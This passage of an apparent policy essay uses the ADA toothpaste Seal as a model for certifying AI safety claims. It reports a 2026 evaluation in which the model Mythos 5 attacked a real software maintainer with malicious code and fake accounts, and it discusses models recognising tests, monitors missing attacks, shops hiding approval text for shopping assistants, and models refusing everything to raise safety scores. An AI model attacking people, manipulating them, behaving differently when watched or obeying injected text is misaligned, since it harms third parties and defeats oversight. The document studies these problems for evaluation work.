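| Abrasivity | At most 250 on a scale where a reference abrasive scores 100 |
| Sugars | None that mouth bacteria readily ferment |
| Shelf life | An expiry date if the paste deteriorates in less than 30 months |

Most of these limits protect the user from harm. The 300 mg limit on fluoride restricts how much a child could swallow from one tube. A paste at the maximum strength contains 1.5 mg of fluoride per gram, so its tube can hold at most 200 g. The limit on abrasivity protects dentin, the softer material under the enamel, which can become exposed when enamel wears away or gums recede. This limit is only a pass mark, and the ADA warns against using abrasivity scores to rank toothpastes for safety, because differences between scores below 250 do not correspond to differences in wear that a dentist would see.

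A paste could satisfy the whole table and still do nothing for teeth, as the early pastes with chalk did. The Council therefore also looks at three laboratory measurements of whether the fluoride can work:

- how much of the fluoride is available, meaning free to react with enamel
- how much the paste releases in one minute
- how much fluoride both healthy and weakened enamel absorb from it

All three tests are surrogate measures, meaning quick measurements used in place of counting cavities, the outcome people care about. Measuring the available fluoride would have exposed the failed sodium fluoride pastes within days. The one-minute test matters because people brush only briefly, and fluoride that takes an hour to come loose will already have been spat out. The absorption test comes closest to measuring the real outcome, and it includes weakened enamel because fluoride can repair early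 decay.

The measurements show whether fluoride gets from the tube into the tooth. The evidence that fluoride in the tooth leads to fewer cavities comes from trials that researchers have run on other fluoride toothpastes since the 1950s. The Council can rely on those trials as long as the new toothpaste works the same way as the ones tested.

A company needs a new clinical trial when that condition fails. If it replaces fluoride with a different active ingredient against decay, the toothpaste falls outside the FDA's monograph and the company must run trials for the government. The toothpaste still could not earn this Seal, since every paste with the ADA's cavity claim must contain fluoride. If the company adds an ingredient to support a further claim, such as reducing gingivitis, it has to test the new benefit on people because fluoride measurements don't capture it. A conventional fluoride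 paste with only the cavity claim appears to need no new trial, since the ADA names only laboratory studies for it. The article in Dimensions of Dental Hygiene describes two clinical studies as part of every application, but that is probably too broad, given the laboratory route that P&G's course describes. Both qualified sites offer clinical trials of fluoride toothpaste for companies that want or need one.

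*European Organization for Caries Research Workshop* (Martinez-Mier, Tenuta and colleagues, 2019) reports on a meeting of experts about the methods for measuring available fluoride. These methods date back decades and drew on the clinical trials of that time, and the experts thought they needed updating. Tenuta now chairs the Council's Seal subcommittee, so the people who run the programme are well aware of the problem. Pastes with almost the same fluoride content can also differ more than threefold in how much fluoride they deliver to early decay. Shoppers cannot learn this from the Seal, because its wording is the same for a paste that barely passes and one that passes easily.

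### Review and the statement on the pack

The finished application goes to the Council, which in 2014 had 16 members appointed by the ADA's governing body and a seventeenth seat for the latest winner of the association's research medal. The Council also drew on more than 80 outside consultants for expertise in products as varied as mouthguards, nicotine gum and water filters. Members, staff and consultants sign a code of conduct that requires them to keep the company's submission confidential. Outsiders can therefore read the requirements for a category but not the data showing that a given toothpaste met them.

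The reviewers read the packaging and advertising as well as the studies. Curro and Burrell give the example of a brand name that suggests a toothpaste cures gum disease, which the Council would refuse without sufficient evidence even if the rest of the label were accurate. The company must also support any other claims it prints on the pack, according to ADA's *Trusted products, backed by science*. This prevents a company from winning the Seal for a modest claim and printing an unsupported one next to it.

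A product that earns the Seal displays it in a box with the Seal statement, a short list of the benefits that the Council accepted. The ADA shortened the statement in 2016 to make it easier for consumers to read. The statement for a fluoride toothpaste is now "Helps prevent cavities", without the mention of careful cleaning and regular visits to the dentist that the Council included in its 1960 finding on Crest.

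The ADA has become more relaxed about companies promoting the Seal. Curro and Burrell wrote in 2014 that the ADA did not want companies to use the Seal in marketing campaigns, although it could give permission to promote the Seal's significance. The ADA now offers manufacturers a toolkit for their advertising and social media, and a video to show to retailers, according to its *Stand out in the oral care market*.

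### Families of products and fees

The ADA lets a manufacturer submit up to ten versions of a product as a single "family". The versions may differ in size, colour, flavour, model or dose. An ADA application form that was still online in 2026, at an address marked as old, sets out the terms. The company can add a version within 120 days without a further fee or a separate review. After that, it pays a smaller fee for each addition. If the original application includes an eleventh version, the company pays a second family fee. Children's products always need a separate application.

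This saves the Council from repeating nearly identical reviews, but it is safe only if the versions are alike in the ways that matter for the claim. A new colour usually doesn't affect the claim, but a new abrasive may, as the history of fluoride toothpaste showed.

The known fees are these:

| Date | Charge |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $14,500 to apply, then $3,500 a year |
| Old form, still online in 2026 | $20,000 for a product or family |
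| Same form | $2,800 for each later addition to a family, or $1,000 for chewing gum and food |

At the 2014 rates, a company that paid the yearly fee five times spent $32,000 on one five-year term. The old form has no yearly fee, so a family of ten flavours would cost $2,000 per flavour for the same period. A company that applied with nine flavours and added the tenth a year later would pay $22,800. These figures exclude the studies, and clinical trials can easily cost more than the review.

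The ADA does not publish its current fee and asks interested companies to fill in a contact form. When Nguyen asked in 2022 whether the older figures still applied, the ADA could not confirm them before her article appeared. The ADA says that companies pay an administrative fee toward the cost of the review, not for the Seal itself. A dentist Nguyen interviewed thought that a conglomerate like Colgate could handle the process more easily than a small brand. A toothpaste without the Seal may therefore be as good as one with it, because its maker may never have applied.

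### Renewal, changes and withdrawal

According to the American Dental Association in 2025, a company that changes a product's composition during the Seal's five-year term must send the ADA updated chemical and safety data before selling the new version with the Seal. The Council may require more tests if the change could affect safety or effectiveness. According to P&G's course for dentists, the rule is stricter, and a changed formula needs a new application. Either way, the ADA depends on the manufacturer to report the change. Curro and Burrell write that the Council also requires data from after the product goes on sale, because long use by many people sometimes reveals side effects that a small trial missed.

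After five years, the company has to renew the Seal, and the product has to meet the requirements in force at that time. The Council reviews these requirements regularly, so even a toothpaste that has not changed can fail. According to Curro and Burrell, most withdrawals result from changes to the programme, such as a revised guideline or the end of a category, and the ADA rarely withdraws the Seal because a company broke the licence agreement. In the 1970s, for example, the Council decided that disinfectants called quaternary ammonium compounds no longer disinfected well enough, and it closed the whole category.

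Colgate Total went through nearly every part of this system. In the 1990s Colgate-Palmolive applied for the Seal for a toothpaste that contained fluoride and triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient. Because the monograph did not cover triclosan, the toothpaste also needed a new drug application at the FDA. The company claimed that the toothpaste reduced plaque and gingivitis, cavities, and tartar above the gumline, and had to follow several of the ADA's guidelines to prove these claims. The review took several years. Curro and Burrell call it the most complex the Council had undertaken up to then but otherwise uneventful, which they credit to the company's frequent and open contact with the Council's staff. Colgate-Palmolive later showed that the toothpaste also worked against bad breath and surface stains.

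By 2019 no toothpaste with triclosan was on sale in the United States, and Colgate Total now has a different formula under the same name. Laboratory tests could again support the cavity claim for a new fluoride paste, but the trials on plaque and gingivitis had tested a paste with triclosan, and their results did not carry over to a paste without it. Customers could not tell from the name that part of the evidence no longer applied. Because submissions are confidential, they also cannot see what evidence the company gave the Council to replace it.

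### Products for dentists

The Seal once also covered professional products, such as the materials and instruments dentists use on patients. The ADA ended that part of the programme on December 31, 2004. Curro and Burrell give no reason for the decision, and the ADA does not seem to have published one. The ADA later launched a newsletter, the Professional Product Review, to continue informing dentists about products outside the Seal programme.

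Two decades later the ADA decided to certify professional products again. Decisions in Dentistry's *New ADA Forsyth Certification Program to Evaluate Professional Dental Products* (2024) announced a separate mark, which the ADA would run with the ADA Forsyth Institute, an oral health research centre, from autumn 2025. The launch was delayed, and in August 2025 the ADA planned to open the programme, now called ADA Forsyth Certified, to applications in early 2026. It expected most reviews to take six to ten weeks after receiving the documents, samples and payment, or longer if a product needed clinical tests.

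The six planned categories include bone grafts, high-speed drills, protective equipment and products that keep microbes out of the water in dental units. By October 2025 the ADA had closed a round of public comments on draft requirements for the water products. The list also includes prescription-strength fluoride toothpaste, although the Seal now has a category for the type that patients use at home. The ADA reserves the new mark for products that only professionals use, so toothpastes of similar strength may carry different marks depending on whether professionals or patients use them.

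## Choosing a safety claim that can be tested

A certifier first has to decide what claim its mark stands for. The Council's claim, that a toothpaste "helps prevent cavities", was unusually well suited to testing. Dentists can count cavities, and children get many of them. Researchers could give a control group ordinary toothpaste. Chemists knew how fluoride protects enamel, so laboratory tests could later replace new trials. A toothpaste also works the same way in a trial as at home.

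The narrow claim that an assistant does not spend the user's money without confirmation meets some of these conditions, but the broad claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from a model's misalignment is low meets almost none.

### How the two claims compare with the dental one

Payments are easy to count, since each one leaves a record that a tester can compare with what the user approved. But the certifier must first define what counts as confirming a purchase. A user might approve a $40 pair of shoes, and the assistant might then pay $49 because the shop added $9 for delivery. Another user might have told the assistant in January to keep the house stocked with coffee. Reasonable people could disagree about whether either user confirmed the purchase, and a developer will prefer the definition under which its product passes. The broad claim has no unit to count, because nobody has agreed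 on what qualifies as a catastrophe, and "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a billion.

Comparing the rates of rare events requires a large sample. If children using ordinary toothpaste each develop four new damaged tooth surfaces a year, a control group of 200 children will have 800 in a year. If an AI assistant wrongly spends money once in 10,000 tasks on average, a tester would need about 470,000 tasks with a safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the safeguard halves this rate. There are no events to compare for the broad claim, because no misaligned model has yet caused a catastrophe.

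Control groups are easier to arrange for AI than for toothpaste. A toothpaste trial has to compare different children, but a tester can give two versions of an assistant the same errand a thousand times, with one sentence changed between them. The tester could even calculate something like the prevented fraction, as the share of unconfirmed purchases that a safeguard avoids. But the narrow claim is stronger than a claim of reduction. A toothpaste can help prevent cavities even if some of its users get them, whereas a single unconfirmed purchase disproves the claim that an assistant does not make any. Testing cannot prove that a failure never happens, so the certifier has to restate the narrow claim as a limit on how often it happens.

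The narrow claim has a known mechanism if the developer routes every payment through an ordinary program that waits for the user to press a button, because an engineer can read the program and see why it works. But if the assistant asks first only because training made it tend to, nobody can yet say reliably in which situations that tendency will fail. The broad claim depends largely on such tendencies.

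### What a clean test record supports

Suppose an assistant completes *n* test errands without a failure, and each errand independently has the same probability *p* of failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For an assistant that handles a million errands a day, the formula gives:

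| Clean trials | Failure rate the trials support | Failures a day they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | At most 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | At most 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | At most 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true number of failures may be much lower than the figure in the last column, or zero. One failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer whose assistant fails once in 3,000 errands can claim only that it fails in at most about 1 in 630.

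By the same formula, the broad claim is impractical to test. If "low" meant at most one chance in 10,000 per year, testing it would require 30,000 years of use without a failure. Running many copies of the model at once would not shorten the wait much, because the copies share flaws and may all fail in the same circumstances.

Even for the narrow claim, the formula relies on two assumptions that AI testing often breaks. The first is that the trials are independent, but a tester who writes 30 shopping scenarios and runs each one 100 times learns little about how the assistant would handle a thirty-first. The second is that the trials are a random sample of the situations the assistant will encounter in use.

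Dishonest users and sellers deliberately make the second assumption false. A fraudulent shop profits when an assistant pays without asking, whereas nobody profits when a toothpaste fails. The shop could hide text on its web page telling the assistant that the user has already approved the order. If one wording works, the shop can use it on every visit, and other shops can copy it. An assistant that fails on 1 in 1,000 ordinary errands could then fail on nearly every visit to those shops. A random sample of ordinary errands would almost never include the trick, so a certifier also needs people who try to break the assistant. It should report their results separately.

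Tests can also be misleading when nobody is attacking the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that benchmark performance does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. People in a toothpaste trial also know they are in one and may brush more carefully, but both groups do so, and comparing them cancels the effect. In an AI test, the product itself can have this awareness, and a control group does not remove it.

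An accident in July 2026 led to a detailed study of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well several models could hack into a simulated network. It had left internet access on and switched some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

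Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by rebuilding the episode with simulated websites (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels of added information. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

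After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 statements in place. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. When asked, it often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't real. It most often argued that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Most of the other models in the experiment also attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm someone. A certifier therefore cannot test the narrow claim by asking an assistant whether it would spend money without permission.

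Järviniemi and colleagues next tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises, each with a stated target, and recorded whether each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
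| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Two models have clean records, but neither record would justify a mark. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked difficult, so it might go further where attacking is easy. For Opus 5.5, 300 clean runs put the upper bound on its failure rate at 1%, or 3% if repeated runs of the same exercise add no information.

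Opus 5.5 may also have recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs that its alignment was being tested, while Anthropic's newer models, which attacked far less, raised this possibility much more often. UK AISI's researchers write that they cannot confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI over whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement, but UK AISI's researchers do not choose between the two explanations.

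Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could be hurt. This doesn't fully excuse the attacks, because models can also mistake real settings for simulations. In July, Mythos 5 called real people simulated. OpenAI has also found models stating that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that the setting is not real. A certifier should therefore count a failure heavily against a claim, and give a pass less weight if the model could tell it was being tested.

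How much less depends on how strongly awareness changes behaviour, and recent findings differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a nearly total effect in models that underperformed after prompts designed to make them think about being evaluated. In 2,402 of 2,419 cases the model's written reasoning mentioned the evaluation, and replacing that reasoning with neutral text restored the right answer.

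In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem directly altered a model's internal signals that represent being under evaluation and found that its compliance with harmful requests changed too, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recounts. So awareness can affect safety behaviour, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the model and on whether the situation gives it a reason to act differently. A certifier would have to measure the effect for the model it is judging.

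A certifier can't dependably tell from a model's written answers whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that a simple statistical probe of the internal signals of six openly available models could separate test prompts from ordinary conversations. The probe's best score for each model was above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written answers showed no awareness of being tested, and the prompts that looked most test-like internally were hardly more likely to draw a comment. Part of what the probe detected may have been style, since benchmark questions don't read like casual chat, but a certifier still should not take a model's silence about testing as proof that it didn't recognize the test.

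Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked on being tested. For the narrow claim, the certifier can work around this problem by later comparing the test results with records of real payments. There is no safe way to do the same for the broad claim, because the real-world result that would show that a test was misleading is a catastrophe.

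### Whether safety scores predict harm

The Council accepts fluoride uptake instead of cavity counts because decades of trials link fluoride in toothpaste to less decay. AI has surrogate measures too, mainly scores on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. For most benchmarks, nobody has shown that a better score means less harm.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only risks the designers had specified in advance, and 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm people suffer.

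One of their proposals is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that type

Suppose a model scores the same on a benchmark for two types of harmful request, refusing 95% of each. If one type makes up 1 in 100 real requests and the other 1 in 100,000, the model will answer the first type in 5 of every 10,000 requests and the second in 5 of every 10 million. This calculation leaves out severity, and a certifier may care more about the rarer type if it concerns biological weapons.

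A simpler flaw of refusal rates is that a model can raise its rate by refusing everything. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology questions of varying danger and compared their refusal rates with Youden's J, the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, but its J was close to zero. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often. The narrow claim that an assistant never spends money without confirmation has the same weakness, because an assistant can meet it by not buying anything.

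The scores also conflict. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran several benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as talk. The three with the widest coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. On one of them, a program that labels every case "unsafe" scored 0.690 on the headline measure, higher than five of 21 real models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that even a model's tendency to decline harmful requests involves several traits, since several underlying dimensions predicted responses far better than a single one. Similarly, if two fluoride tests ranked toothpastes in unrelated orders, they could not both be reliable substitutes for measuring cavities.

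Many benchmark designers also do not report how uncertain their results are. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks of all kinds, including safety. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. Without such estimates or tests, a customer cannot tell whether a model that scores 94 is safer than one that scores 92 or merely had a luckier run.

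OpenAI has come closer to a surrogate like the dental ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers took the openings of recent real conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the replies that showed misbehaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 undesirable behaviours to check against real use afterwards. For behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, according to a summary of the paper. Forecasts from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The replayed conversations were also much closer to real use on measures of evaluation awareness.

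The forecasts are less good at predicting the actual rate. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the typical error was a factor of 1.5 and the worst was about tenfold. An outside certifier without access to private conversations would do somewhat worse. When OpenAI made the predictions from WildChat, a public collection of chats, 95% fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. A measured rate of 1 in 10,000 could therefore mean a true rate anywhere from 1 in 900 to 1 in 110,000. That is precise enough to support a claim of "at most 1 in 500", but not "at most 1 in 5,000".

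OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, and the method predicts how often a model misbehaves but not how much damage results. It is hardest to apply to agents, such as a shopping assistant, because a tester must imitate the files, websites and other software that affect their behaviour. Still, OpenAI compared its forecasts with later results, which most benchmark designers don't do. Nobody can make that comparison for the broad claim until there have been catastrophes to compare scores with.

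### Safety cases

Supporters of safety cases reply that engineers approve many things that could not be tested in a trial. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required one from the operators of offshore oil installations since the 1990s. Regulators there examine how a fire could start and what would stop it spreading, and they can do this without data from a large number of actual fires.

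A good safety case could make the narrow claim much stronger. The developer might show that the model never sees the user's card number, that every payment passes through a separate program, and that the program releases money only after the user presses a button. Suppose the model completes 3,000 errands without attempting an unconfirmed payment, and the payment program blocks 3,000 deliberate attempts to get past it. Each result puts the failure rate at no more than 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If the two failures are independent, an unconfirmed payment goes through at most once in a million errands. Reaching that figure takes 6,000 trials instead of 3 million, though the confidence may drop to 90%.

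This argument depends mostly on the assumption of independence. A lock that stops an occasional blunder may not stop a capable model that is looking for another route. In the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 considered one way of reaching an outsider after another and often gave up only when all of them seemed closed. Testers should therefore check the payment program against both random errors and a model that is trying to get around it.

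For the broad claim, a developer could argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it has no tendency to try. The first argument is probably the strongest today. METR, an outside evaluator, relied mainly on limited capabilities when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. But that argument stops holding as models improve. In the hacking exercises, the more capable Mythos 5 attacked far more often than Opus 4.8 did, and each newer OpenAI model attacked more often than the one before it.

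The argument from safeguards has failed once in practice. One common safeguard is a monitor, a second AI system that reads a model's reasoning and reports anything alarming. Anthropic investigated a separate incident involving Mythos 5 and concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the attack, because the model's mistaken reasoning made it look legitimate.

Evidence that a model has no tendency to cause harm is the hardest to get. UK AISI considers it significantly harder to establish whether a model will misbehave than what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. The result is encouraging, but two of the models often refused to engage, and their refusals don't show how they would have done the work.

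A safety case for the broad claim is still useful to experts, who can identify and challenge its weakest step. A mark on a product shows only the conclusion. A certifier could reasonably grant a mark for one well-tested step, such as the payment lock, and publish its opinion of the larger argument, including its doubts, in a written report.

### Wording the claim

The dental wording is short because the ADA publishes long requirements behind it. An AI certifier could do the same, and print "Pays without your approval in fewer than 1 in 1,000 shopping tasks" on the product while a public document defines each word. A few rules follow from the problems above:

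- Describe an event that an outsider can observe and count. "Pays without approval" qualifies, and "respects the user's wishes" does not.
- Give a maximum rate and say what it is a share of. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of one exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that turned up four serious incidents, or one per 120 million. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the second figure is reassuring mainly because of what it counts.
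- Name the version, the permissions it had, and the safeguards that were on.
- State whether the rate covers ordinary use only or also deliberate attacks, and for how long the attackers tried.
- Require a minimum of useful work, so that an assistant cannot pass by refusing to shop.
- If the evidence is a benchmark score, claim only the score, unless someone has shown that it predicts the harm.

Vague claims are usually easy to spot because they use adjectives in place of numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives examples from developers' own policies. One calls for monitors with "a high recall rate", meaning they should catch a large share of harmful behaviour, but sets no figure. Another relies on "significant evidence" without saying what counts as significant. Phrases such as "designed to" and "committed to" are another warning sign because they describe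 the developer's effort and remain true however the product behaves. A certifier can also ask the developer which test result would make it withdraw the claim. If the developer cannot name one, the claim is too vague to certify.

The broad claim fails this test, but a developer could offer a narrower one that a certifier could check, such as "In 3,000 different simulated hacking exercises, this model attacked a system outside the exercise fewer than three times." The certifier would then have to make sure that the developer did not advertise the result as proof that the risk of catastrophe is low.

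## Getting the evidence when the developer holds it

The ADA keeps manufacturers' submissions confidential, so the Seal is not based on open data. Outsiders can still check a dental claim in several ways without seeing the submission, but an AI certifier could use only some of them.

### What outsiders can check about a toothpaste

Researchers published the first successful trial of the Indiana paste in 1954, six years before the Council recognized Crest. A sceptical dentist could read the report without help from P&G or the Council. A rival manufacturer could buy a tube and have a laboratory measure how much of the fluoride was available to react with enamel. The Council receives the list of ingredients, and the ADA can test the product.

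AI developers publish scores and selected examples in their system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that this public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. A university could supply the missing evidence for the narrow claim about unconfirmed spending by running its own trial and publishing the results.

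Anyone can also subscribe to a released assistant and test it by having it shop. But a subscriber normally gets the model with all its safeguards on, and the developer can change the model between two tests without changing its name. A subscription is of little use for testing the broad claim about catastrophic risk, because much of the danger comes from models used inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from the company's own use, and also covers unreleased models.

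AI models have no good equivalent of a toothpaste's list of ingredients. A chemist who reads that a toothpaste combines sodium fluoride with chalk can predict that it will fail. The closest thing to a model's formula is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and nobody can predict how the model will behave just from reading them. Reviewers can run experiments with the weights, but they also need records of how the company trained, tested and used the model.

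The ADA's confidentiality therefore does the public fairly little harm. A competitor with a laboratory could expose a manufacturer that misled the Council about its fluoride, but probably only a developer's own staff could reveal that it had misled a certifier about the broad claim.

### Why developers keep test data closed

Developers have four main reasons to withhold evidence, and a certifier should treat each one differently.

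**Trade secrets.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the things the company cannot share publicly for commercial reasons. Those reasons justify keeping the information from competitors, but not from reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement, as members of the Council do. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and prospective buyers. Some of the information that AI companies withhold should arguably reach competitors too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers at AI companies study one another's risk reports to learn how to train and monitor models safely, but find too little detail to help much. Cotra works at the evaluator METR but was writing for herself.

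A transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon should stay private, and perhaps only a few members of the review team should read it. The certifier can still publish how many such transcripts it found and how serious they were. If a tester finds a wording that tricks a shopping assistant into paying, the certifier can publish the success rate immediately and the wording after the developer fixes the fault.

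Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorized answers. An AI certifier therefore has to keep its questions secret from the developer as well as the public. The ADA doesn't have this problem with toothpaste, so it can publish its fluoride tests in full. An AI certifier can still describe the kinds of task it uses, print a few examples, and release the whole set once it stops using it.

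**Bad results.** A developer may fear lawsuits or lost sales, but a certifier cannot accept either as a reason to withhold a result that bears on the claim. Even a little selective reporting can make a test misleading. An assistant that fails on average once in 1,000 errands has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, so a single test would seldom make it look better than it is. If the developer ran the same test 20 times without telling the certifier, it would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one clean record to submit. The remedy is for the developer to register each test with the certifier before running it and to hand over every result.

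Readers cannot tell from a redacted passage why it was redacted, so they depend on a reviewer who has seen the original text and is allowed to state the reason publicly.

### What each level of assurance requires

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which grade how much confidence an audit supports. They differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust what the company says.

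| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information the company provides | Mainly properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | A broader view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
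| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with higher confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent checking to detect a company that is trying to deceive | That no deception large enough to matter took place | Not yet feasible |

Kahn reported in Fortune that the proposal's top level is meant to be good enough for international treaties on AI. The Council has never needed such a high standard to judge toothpaste, because one laboratory test could expose a company that lied about its fluoride.

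The access that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes includes the model's internal workings, training processes, how the company allocates computing power, records of its decisions, and interviews with staff. How much access an auditor needs depends on the audit's scope and the level it aims for. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarize records that the company will not let any outsider read, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

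Developers now describe a similar aim. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and in October 2026 it began giving a METR team access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators who work inside a company can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release, and talk to employees directly. By the description above, this access is a step from AAL-1 toward AAL-2.

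The two accounts differ more on who sets the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for standard terms of engagement because developers grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Until such standards exist, a developer can offer generous access and later narrow it without breaking any rule. The ADA, by contrast, tells every applicant in a category to submit the same kinds of evidence.

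### METR's review of the broad claim

On October 20, 2026, METR published the clearest public example of an outsider checking the broad claim. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

Anthropic had set out that case as a chain of eight claims. It argued first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without the company noticing). It then argued that the misalignment it knows of would cause little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Further claims concerned misalignment that appears only in certain situations, the safeguards that would limit the damage, and whether the company had thought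 of all the important dangers. Anthropic was least sure of its safeguards against the worst case, and thought it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe if a model did have hidden and pervasive misalignment. The case therefore depends heavily on the models being unable, or not inclined, to cause one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included some examples redacted from the public version. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and they were engaged before Anthropic offered its new, deeper access.

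Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

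Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented, and none of them altered a conclusion.

### Whether the review could support a seal

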